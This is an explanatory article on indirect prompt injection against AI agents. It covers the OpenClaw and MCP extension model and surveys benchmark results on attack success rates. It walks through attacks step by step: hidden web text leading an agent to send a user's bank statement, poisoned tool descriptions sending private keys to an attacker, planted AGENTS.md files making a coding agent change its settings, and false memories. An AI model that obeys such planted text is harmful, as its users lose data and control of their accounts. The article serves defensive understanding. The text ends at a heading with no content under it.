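# Indirect prompt injection, malicious skills and the spread of configuration errors in AI agent platforms

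## What are agent platforms, and what is indirect prompt injection?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. The tools may let it search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or run commands. An agent platform is the software that runs agents and connects them to tools, accounts, memory and extensions. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email, file or other content that an agent is likely to read, and the agent acts on them as if its user had given them.

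Writers on the subject have never agreed on what separates an agent from a chatbot. For security, permission to act matters most. A chatbot that follows planted text gives a bad answer, while an agent that follows it can send, delete or buy something in its user's name.

### The agent loop

When the owner of an email assistant types "answer Maria about Thursday", the platform first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive for its next output. The context includes the platform's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation and the new request. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, a tutorial for programmers, the model has no access to the user's history or to its own capabilities unless the platform includes them in the context.

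The model then produces either a reply or a structured request to run a tool with specific parameters. The platform intercepts the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, so the model never opens the mailbox itself. For Maria's message, the requests might be to search the inbox, check Thursday's calendar and send the answer, in that order. The model then writes a line telling the owner that the job is done. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes the same cycle of reasoning, tool selection and tool execution, with each result feeding the next round of reasoning.

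So Maria's email ends up in the same stretch of text as the owner's request, along with anything in the email that looks like an order. The platform checks the model's requests, but some of these checks cover only their form. In OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, for example, the platform validates the arguments of a tool call against the tool's schema, which describes the fields the tool expects and their types. A correctly formed request to email the wrong person passes this check. Stopping it takes a further control that somebody has switched on, such as an approval prompt or a list of permitted recipients.

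### OpenClaw and its earlier names

Most of the publicly documented cases of malicious agent extensions concern OpenClaw, a free and open-source agent platform. It runs on the user's computer, sends the context to an outside model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and receives instructions through messaging apps like Signal, Telegram and Discord. A central process called the Gateway connects the chats, the models and the tools.

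Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on January 27, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and OpenClaw three days later. Security write-ups from those weeks use whichever name was current, so Clawdbot and Moltbot refer to the same program. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious instructions in OpenClaw skills, reported that the project had over 141,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site. By March 2, 2026, it had 247,000. Stars are bookmarks, so they are a fair sign of interest but don't reliably show how many people run the software.

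OpenClaw's security design assumes that each Gateway serves either one operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who do not trust one another should run separate Gateways with separate credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open accounts). This is a sensible way to limit who may give the agent orders, but it does little to control what the agent reads, because a stranger can send it an email without having an account on the Gateway.

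### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

Users extend an agent in several ways, and the security of each depends on where its code runs and with whose permissions.

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. OpenClaw's *Skills* requires only a text file that starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. OpenClaw lists the available skills in the system prompt (the standing instructions in the context), and the model reads a skill's full text when a task calls for it. Much of a skill is therefore text that the model follows using the agent's existing tools, rather than code that runs. Any scripts run when the agent starts them, either on the owner's machine or inside a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access) if the owner has set one up. Either way, the skill works with the agent's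 permissions, which is why Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* rates malicious code in a skill as a critical threat.

One page of OpenClaw's documentation tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. Another page, *Tool and agent permissions*, tells them to treat skill folders as trusted code and to restrict who can modify them. Both recommendations are right, because a skill is a stranger's work before installation, but afterwards the agent treats it as part of its own instructions. With the default settings, an edit to an installed skill takes effect at the agent's next turn, even in a running session.

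A plugin is program code that extends the platform itself. In OpenClaw, it runs inside the Gateway process, with the Gateway's permissions. It can add text to the system prompt and intercept a tool's parameters or results. OpenClaw's tool sandbox does not contain plugins, because it isolates the tools and leaves the Gateway on the host machine. Installing or updating a plugin is enough to execute code. Plugins can also include their own skills.

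Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are the third kind of extension and the least tied to any single platform. Before Anthropic released the protocol in late 2024, every new data source needed its own custom connection to an AI system, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Developers can now expose their data or service through an MCP server, and any application with an MCP client can connect to it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, a fourfold increase within the year.

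An MCP server can be local or remote, and the two kinds have quite different permissions. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the part of the specification that covers local servers, has the client launch the server as a subprocess on the same computer and exchange messages with it directly. The server may then have much the same privileges as the client. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy states that "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run." A remote server runs on its operator's machines and, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, typically serves many clients at once. Its access to a user's accounts depends on access tokens, which are credentials whose "scopes" list the permitted actions. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a minimal set of scopes and adding more only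 when an operation needs them, because anyone who steals a token can do everything its scopes permit. Results from both local and remote servers enter the context like any other tool result.

Many of these extensions come from hubs, public sites from which users or agents install them. ClawHub is OpenClaw's hub for skills and plugins. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes a registry that is open to publishing and screens releases through upload gates, automated checks, user reports and moderators. Each release is a fixed version, and one command updates every ClawHub skill in an agent's workspace. OpenClaw shows a warning before a user installs a plugin from an arbitrary code repository, but it treats ClawHub packages as coming from a trusted source. Users therefore depend heavily on the hub's screening, because a publisher who gets a malicious skill past it can reach the credentials of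 everyone who installs that skill.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In both attacks, the system treats data as an instruction. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text.

In direct injection, the user is the attacker. For example, a developer might build a translation service by instructing a model to translate whatever the user enters, and a user might then enter an instruction to ignore the translation task and print something else. The risk falls mostly on the developer. In February 2023, a Stanford student used this method to make Microsoft's Bing Chat reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney.

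In indirect injection, the user is the target rather than the attacker. The attacker writes something that another person's agent will read, and that person is at risk despite having typed nothing wrong, and may never see the text. The attacker can be an ordinary person. Job applicants, for example, have hidden white text on a white background in their résumés to get a good rating from screening software.

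Jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, targets the model's own safeguards. A person jailbreaks a chatbot by persuading it to give advice that its maker trained it to refuse. The programmer Simon Willison has argued for distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because an injection often needs no jailbreak, although an attacker may combine the two. For example, an injected instruction might tell an email assistant to forward a message, a routine task that safeguards against dangerous content aren't designed to block.

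In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI under the name "command injection". That same month, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and used the phrase "prompt-injection". Willison arrived at the term independently that September and popularized it. These early discussions were mostly about users tricking an application they were typing into.

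*Not what you've signed up for*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, extended prompt injection to attackers who take no part in the conversation. In the attacks it described, a model follows text from outside the conversation as if it were the user's instruction. The paper showed these attacks working against several systems, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's Codex. Widespread deployment of agents built on language models only began to pick up late that year. The tools that make the attack damaging to its victims, such as those for sending mail and running commands on a personal computer, became common after the paper came out.

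### Configuration errors, bugs and payloads

Planted text does the most damage when an agent has more permission than it needs, usually because of how it was configured. A configuration error is a setting, permission or default that lets a system do something its operator did not intend, even though the code works as written. A software bug is a fault in the code that makes a program behave differently from how its developers intended, and they fix it with a new version. A payload is the part of an attack that does the harm, and it consists of program code or instructions to the agent that someone planted deliberately.

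Whether a setting is an error depends on what the operator wanted. OpenClaw lets an operator pair a Mac with the Gateway, which can then run commands on that Mac. If the Mac's settings allow full access and never ask for approval, OpenClaw calls this "expected behavior, not a bug, unless your deployment needs a tighter stance". Those settings may suit one person with one laptop, but they are a configuration error in an office whose administrator believed that every command would trigger an approval prompt. Because OpenClaw considers the behavior expected, no patch will change it.

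Defaults can produce an error without anyone changing a setting. By default, an OpenClaw agent with access to the message tool can take a request in one chat service and send a message in another. Installations that omit the setting that controls this adopt the default when they upgrade, and only an explicit "false" keeps the restriction. An operator who had relied on the restriction without setting it explicitly would lose it in a routine update, even though the code worked as intended.

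The MCP project similarly divides responsibility between itself and the people who deploy its software. It accepts authentication bypasses and memory-safety faults in its official kits as vulnerabilities to fix, but it expects deployers to isolate any local server that should have reduced privileges.

An agent's tendency to follow planted text does not fit neatly under any of these headings. The model can treat a stranger's text as an instruction even when the platform's code has no faults and its settings match the operator's wishes.

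### How the three meet in one mailbox

Suppose the owner of the email assistant wants it only to read mail and draft replies. During set-up, a consent screen asks for permission to read, draft, send and delete all at once, and the owner accepts. The permission to send is now a configuration error. The platform is also supposed to ask the owner before any mail goes to an unfamiliar address, but a bug makes it check only the main recipient and not the people in copy. For months, neither fault causes any trouble.

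A stranger then sends the owner an email containing a payload, a paragraph instructing the agent to send recent invoices to a known supplier and copy in an outside address. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the mail tool returns the messages, and the payload enters the model's context with them. If the model follows it, the platform receives a well-formed request to send a message. The agent has permission to send it, and the safeguard misses the copied address. The invoices go out under the owner's name, and the summary may still look normal.

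Without permission to send, the agent could at worst have spoiled the summary or written an odd draft for the owner to delete after reading the same paragraph. Fixing the bug would have shown the owner a question about the unknown address and given them a chance to refuse. Neither change would have made the model less likely to follow the instructions in the paragraph.

The attacker could also have delivered the payload through a skill, without sending any email. The payload would then have remained among the agent's own instructions, available day after day. If the owner had shared the set-up with forty colleagues as a template, all forty assistants would have had permission to send email.

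## How can text in a web page or an email take over an agent's actions?

When attackers plant instructions for an agent, the agent itself carries out most of the attack, often while its user is busy with something else.

### From a planted paragraph to a tool call

Suppose a woman moving house asks her agent to compare three removal firms. The agent can browse the web, fill in forms and search her mailbox. One of the firms is a fraud, and its price page states, in white text on a white background, that quotes are valid only if customers include their latest bank statement with their enquiry.

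The agent opens the page as part of the task. Its browsing tool converts the page to plain text, so the white paragraph looks like the others. The platform adds this text to the context, after the woman's request. The model chooses its next step based on everything in the context. The paragraph now reads like part of getting a quote, so the model requests a mailbox search for a bank statement. The request is well formed, so the platform runs the search and returns the result. With its next request, the model enters the statement in the firm's enquiry form. The woman gets her comparison and may never learn that the agent also sent the firm a bank statement from the mailbox.

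She didn't visit the firm's site or click anything on it. Attacks that need no action from the victim are called "zero-click". On December 5, 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar attacks, collectively called ReLeak, on Microsoft's assistant.

The attack can fail because the agent never opens the page, the browsing tool drops invisible text, or the model ignores the injected paragraph. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models don't do exactly the same thing every time, so a page that fails on one visit may succeed on the next. The attacker pays almost nothing to leave the page up.

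### Instructions and data in one stream

A model receives its context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that every token passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. That mechanism has no built-in way to distinguish instructions from data.

Platforms wrap each part of the context in role tags, which show whether it came from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Developers train models to give these roles different amounts of authority. A web page arrives with a tool tag, which means the model may use the content but should not obey instructions in it. Outsiders don't control the tags, so at first they seem to be a reliable marker of where text came from.

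Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from that activity. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in which they had relabeled the users' messages as tool output. In the four models tested, the classifier gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool text. A model that relied on the tags would have represented them as tool text.

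Text that sounds like a user's registers as user text even when it is labeled as something else. The same measure also predicted whether an attack would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it summarized a web page, the researchers kept the planted command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack worked 2% of the time when the command scored as least like user text on the classifier, and 70% of the time when it scored as most like it.

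The correlation could have another cause, but a second experiment makes the explanation more convincing. The researchers planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, then had another model rewrite it to remove the style but keep the argument. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Training helps somewhat. In one test, most models ignored a standard planted command nearly every time. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models recognizing familiar attacks, because the same models often followed the command when forged reasoning accompanied it. They measured the internal activity of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may keep track of roles better.

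Whether any model could do so perfectly is a theoretical question. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model of the usual design can guarantee it. Imagine an observer who sees the model's internal state for a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

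½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the internal states for trusted and untrusted text differ. It runs from 0, when they have the same distribution, to 1, when they never overlap. At 0.9, even the best possible observer is wrong 5% of the time.

The formula is standard statistics, so the argument depends on whether the states overlap. They do for single tokens before the model has processed the surrounding text, because the word "send" has the same numerical representation in an order as in a news story. But the model bases its decisions on later states, which also reflect the surrounding text and tags. Pant and colleagues assume that these later states overlap but don't prove it. The classifier results make this a reasonable assumption for the models Ye and colleagues tested. Even so, the theorem rules out only a perfect guarantee, and failures could still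 become very rare. It also doesn't apply to systems in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) sensibly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are worth using but do not create a hard security boundary.

### Why the SQL comparison misleads

SQL injection, the attack that prompt injection is named after, has a dependable solution. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command in SQL, a database language, and sends the combined text to the database. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database can't distinguish it from the programmer's command and runs it too.

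In a parameterized query, the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats the surname only as a value to look up, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025, the NCSC published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which calls the comparison dangerous because security professionals who know SQL injection may expect prompt injection to have an equivalent fix.

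David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, based the argument on how databases and language models work. A database engine processes commands and values differently, and parameterized queries enforce that difference. In a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts what comes next from all the text so far, with no separate slot for the surname. Developers try to add a distinction that the technology lacks by using filters, special training and marks around untrusted text. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that they will never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

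SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and safer defaults became normal only after years of breaches. David C fears a similar wave if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data ends up in a computer's memory and runs as code. Computers traditionally keep code and data in the same memory, much as a model receives instructions and data in the same context. Engineers took about three decades to contain the problem with many partial protections, including hardware that prevents code from running in areas reserved for data. David C instead groups buffer overflows with SQL injection, as problems where a fix can enforce the difference between code and data. Despite this disagreement, both want the main protection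 to come from controls that don't depend on the model's judgment.

The SQL comparison remains a good explanation of the cause. Its weakness is that it suggests a cure nobody has found for language models.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes thinking of an agent as a "confused deputy" instead, an older security term for a program with extensive permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. The fraudulent removal firm can't open the woman's mailbox, but her agent can. When the agent searches for a bank statement, the mail service checks its credentials, finds them valid and returns the statement. The check confirms that the agent is hers, but can't establish whether she or the firm prompted the search.

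The agent had logged in properly, so a stronger password would not have helped. Programmers can often repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it act with the permissions of whoever made the request. For an agent, that requires identifying who made each request, which a model can't reliably do from its context. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason.

Willison likewise argues, in a discussion of MCP, that anyone who combines tools that act for a user with content from strangers is in effect letting those strangers use the tools. David C similarly suggests judging the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to everything the agent can operate. In the woman's case, the attacker could read all her mail, among other things.

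### Three conditions for data theft

For an attacker to steal data through an agent, the agent must have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In the woman's case, the three were her mailbox, the firm's web page and the enquiry form.

Without access to the mailbox, the agent might still have treated the paragraph as true, but it would have had no bank statement to enter. The firm could have obtained only what was already in the context, such as her two addresses and the date of her move. That information is also private, but far less useful to a thief.

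To remove the untrusted content, the woman could stop the agent from opening the firms' websites and copy the prices into her request herself. The hidden paragraph would then never reach the model, but she would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Her mailbox would also remain a problem, because it holds private data and anyone can send untrusted content to it.

If the agent cannot send data out, it may still find and read the statement, but the firm never receives it. Blocking web forms and outgoing mail does not fully remove this ability, because any request to a web server can carry information, including a request to load an image. Willison also counts a link that the agent offers the user to click as a way to send data out. A list of approved websites would not have protected the woman either, because it would have included the fraudulent firm, which was one of the three she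 wanted to compare.

Vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can do this for products whose connections they control, but users who combine their own tools don't get this protection. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public bug reports that an attacker might have written, read private code, and submit changes that exposed that code to outsiders.

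The three conditions apply only to data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete files or alter a calendar. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nassi and colleagues in which attackers used an email invitation to turn on a victim's boiler, among other things.

### Web pages, messages and documents

In July 2026, four research teams attacked agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets ranged from Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, to an agent's memory. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) traced all four attacks to the same flaw. However, the routes differ in who can plant the text and how much authority the platform gives it.

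Anyone who can publish a web page or add text to somebody else's can plant instructions there, but the attacker has to wait for an agent to visit. Willison describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. An online guide to integrating a piece of software contained instructions in tiny type that led Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the programmer's workspace, then send them out by visiting a malicious site in a browser. The task looked like ordinary programming, but all three conditions were present.

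An attacker can choose the victim by sending an email. Mascellino (2026) reported in October, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Such an email can succeed even if it doesn't fool the person, because the assistant may act on text that the person never sees.

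Documents add a complication because people forward them. A colleague may forward a supplier's contract in good faith, and the agent then receives a stranger's words from a trusted address. Checking the sender therefore doesn't establish who wrote the text.

### Tool descriptions

An agent's context can also include tool descriptions written by strangers, because whoever runs an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed how an attacker could hide instructions in these descriptions. The company, which sells security products for agents, named the technique "tool poisoning".

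Its researchers built a tool that appeared only to add two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. The tool's description also told the model to read sensitive files and pass their contents along with the numbers. When a user asked for a simple sum, the agent read the user's private login keys and sent them to the malicious server. The tool thus supplied both the untrusted content and the channel for sending data out. Cursor did ask the user to approve the tool call, but the approval window didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the keys.

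In a second experiment, the researchers connected an agent to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description included a false rule about how the email tool worked. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never had to run the adding tool, because the description was already in its context.

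Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change a description after the user has approved it. A careful inspection at installation therefore gives no lasting protection unless the platform detects later changes.

Tool poisoning helps an attacker most when the server is remote. A malicious local server may be able to read the user's files directly, but a remote one has to use the agent's access to reach them.

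### Project files that coding agents load automatically

Coding agents read instruction files from the folder in which they start. The most widely shared format is AGENTS.md, a plain text file that tells an agent, for example, how to run a project's tests. OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and other agents use it, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Code has an equivalent, CLAUDE.md, and since September 2026 has read AGENTS.md when CLAUDE.md is missing.

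These files are easy to overlook as a security risk. In *Beyond source code*, a Google analysis, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) point out that an instruction file can be dangerous without containing any exploit code. Scanners that look for known malicious code often find nothing wrong with such a file. An agent may also follow its instructions before the programmer has read them.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes how the firm's monitoring software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Someone had written the file to look like ordinary engineering notes. No malicious code ran, and nobody knows how the file got there.

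Forever Security suggests that a web page could plant instructions for a coding agent. A page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and choose the file's name. Operating systems ask for approval before running an unfamiliar program, but a text file triggers no such check. If the user then starts a coding agent in that folder, for example to tidy it, the agent mistakes the file for its project instructions.

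The firm reproduced this sequence in a demonstration, but David (2026) cautions in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the real attacker may have used another method. The news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking by default, though they show a notification. Brave asked for approval.

*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex ignores an AGENTS.md file unless the folder is trusted, and that Downloads becomes trusted after the user has done some work in it. The planted file made Codex change its own settings before installing the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

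Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of the firm's attempts. Claude Code was harder to attack, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. In about half of their attempts, that file caused the agent to route its traffic through a server they controlled, which exposed the user's login token. The firm, which sells monitoring for agents, reported these figures itself.

Forever Security says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. That seems too generous to the vendors. Codex already ignores these files in folders it doesn't trust, and OpenAI could make it never trust the Downloads folder.

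NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, found another way to plant instructions for Codex in the instruction file AGENTS.md. A malicious software package that the project depended on added them. The attacker must already be able to run some code, so the planted instructions extend an existing compromise.

An attack through a web page works when the model gives a stranger's text more authority than its label allows. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md is different because the platform itself gives the text a trusted label, so a model that recognized every role tag perfectly could still obey a planted file. Tool descriptions raise much the same problem. The important decision is which text to admit as instructions, and the platform makes it before the model reads anything.

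### Long-term memory

Some agents keep notes between conversations. An attacker who gets a false note into that memory can influence the agent long after it has left the page. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings, with an instruction to always recommend it. The assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is canceled, and the assistant recommends the company.

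Separating instructions from data would only partly solve this problem. The order to recommend the company is an instruction, but the claim that it is the official provider is false information. An agent that ignored every order in web pages could still save the claim and rely on it later.

Attackers may not need a web page. In MINJA, an attack that researchers presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, the attacker plants false records in an agent's memory by sending the agent ordinary queries, without direct access to that memory. This matters most for agents whose memory serves several people. TechRadar notes that MINJA's high success rates came from idealized conditions, and that researchers still know little about how such attacks perform in realistic deployments.

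Memory also makes the three conditions for data theft harder to check. On the day of the canceled flight, the assistant might read no web pages, and a record of the conversation would show only the user's question and the assistant's own note. Turning off web access for a sensitive task therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent is free of untrusted content. The user would also have to consider everything earlier tasks had left in its memory.

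## How often do these attacks succeed, and how often are they seen outside tests?

Tests measure how easily an attacker can redirect an agent, but not how many attackers are trying. An agent that fails half its tests might never encounter a real attack, while one that fails once in a thousand attempts might read planted text every day. The evidence on vulnerability is much better than the evidence on real attacks, mainly because researchers can repeat tests, but nobody can monitor every agent in use.

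### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Suppose testers write 40 scenarios and an attacker tries each one 200 times. The testers can report the share of the 8,000 attempts that worked, or the share of the 40 scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. If exactly one attempt succeeded in each scenario, the rate would be 0.5% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

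The success rate also depends on how freely the attacker can adapt. A fixed test gives every agent the same prepared texts, while in an adaptive test the attacker sees how the agent responds and rewrites the planted text until it works or the attempts run out.

Many of the prepared texts come from public competitions. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing, ran one with British and American government institutes and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and they succeeded against every model. With that many attempts, even a very resistant model would probably have failed at least once, so this result is little help in comparing the models.

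### Results for Claude Fable 5.1

Some of the most detailed results come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests published on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on November 9, so the figures are for the previous version. They don't include the effect of Anthropic's dedicated protections against injection.

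| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Success per attempt | Success over repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | 1,804 fixed attacks from competitions | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 tries |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios within 200 tries |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 tries |
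| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker optimized on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios within 200 tries |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Fixed attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios within 10 tries |

The two coding tests used the same model and scenarios. Only the attacker changed, and the success rate per attempt rose sixfold with the stronger one. Both attackers were versions of Shade, a program that Gray Swan trains to write injections. Gray Swan had trained the stronger version for longer and on a wider range of attacks.

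Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test rather than a forecast, because real attackers usually don't know their target's set-up and risk detection with every failed try. That is reasonable for an agent used inside one company, but less so for a popular coding agent, which an attacker can install and practice on in private.

Every successful coding attack was against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic's system uses in place of Fable 5.1 when a safeguard against hacking flags a request. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. In the second, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and never followed the planted text. These results may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the safeguard could have diverted the requests with the most aggressive injections. The success rate across both models matters more to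 users, because they don't choose which model answers.

Newer models aren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier release, did better than Fable 5.1 in both coding tests, where attacks on it succeeded in 0.3% and 19.47% of attempts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticized Anthropic's June card for quietly reporting a decline in protection against prompt injection under a reassuring headline. The analysis found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

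### Why fixed attacks mislead

In an October 2026 test, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how much adapting an injection raises its success rate. Seven agents each received 1,024 tasks, every one containing a planted injection. Testing started with the original injection text and allowed up to 64 attempts, stopping once a checking program confirmed that the attacker's goal had been met.

The original injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. After adaptation, the rates were 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 78.81–95.41% for the other five agents. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against the original injections, at 0.49% compared with 2.05% for Sonnet 5, so a buyer who relied on that test alone would have chosen an agent that adapted attacks defeat about twice as often as Sonnet 5.

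Success rates also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Some goals required only that the agent give the user a false answer, while others required it to change something in an application. Adapted attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time for answer-only goals and 7.90% for the others. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. An overall rate therefore combines false answers with more serious actions, in proportions that vary between benchmarks.

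The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concluded from its first experiments, which NIST published, that evaluations need to be adaptive because new attacks can defeat a system that resists known ones. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also presents an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. AgentDojo, an older benchmark with 97 tasks, is still useful for comparisons with earlier work.

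### Comparing one developer with another

On the mixed tasks in the table, Anthropic reports that the most resistant model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 tries. Most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Gray Swan ran the test, and Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked in the competitions, since attacks tailored to those models would have made them look worse. The gap is large enough that Claude models probably resist these attacks better than the others, but the test used a fixed set of attacks.

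OpenAI reported on October 7, 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection, a failure rate of 2.87%, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). This rate should not be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Fable 5.1, with its rates of 0.1% and 9.26%, because the tasks and attackers differ.

The developers test different kinds of agent. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic had published injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. The tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 used known attacks and covered only connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta had used the AgentDojo benchmark.

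Testing models against the same attacker doesn't make their results fully comparable. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, Gray Swan took 85 records of agents doing coding and personal tasks and replayed them on the new model from the point where an attacker could plant text. Some of the tests ran in OpenClaw. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models, so it may have been better at finding their weaknesses than those of other models. Replaying one agent's earlier steps on a different model can also produce odd behavior. For both reasons, the report advises caution in comparing models.

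The measured success rate can depend on how success is defined. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many model families, scored the same kind of attack in two ways: 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to programmed checks. *INFUSE* also found that agents were no more careful when the task concerned security. On one such task, the attack succeeded 49.1% of the time.

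A benchmark's contents can also change while its name stays the same. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks in Gray Swan's general test succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 tries 2.0% of the time. The September system card gave a figure of 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results, which is the most likely reason for the increase.

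The Decoder's headline referred to a separate result, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The September card again shows no successful attacks on Opus 5 in browsing with Anthropic's strongest protections on. Without them, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios. The result with protections on is good news for people who use the protected product, but it doesn't apply to anyone who connects the same model to a browser through other software.

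Some companies that sell AI security products report much higher failure rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every frontier model failed in most of them. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Security companies benefit commercially when models fail their tests, and developers benefit when their own models pass. These interests don't make the results false, but they are good reasons to check the attacker and the tasks before quoting a percentage.

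### Why a low rate per attempt can still matter

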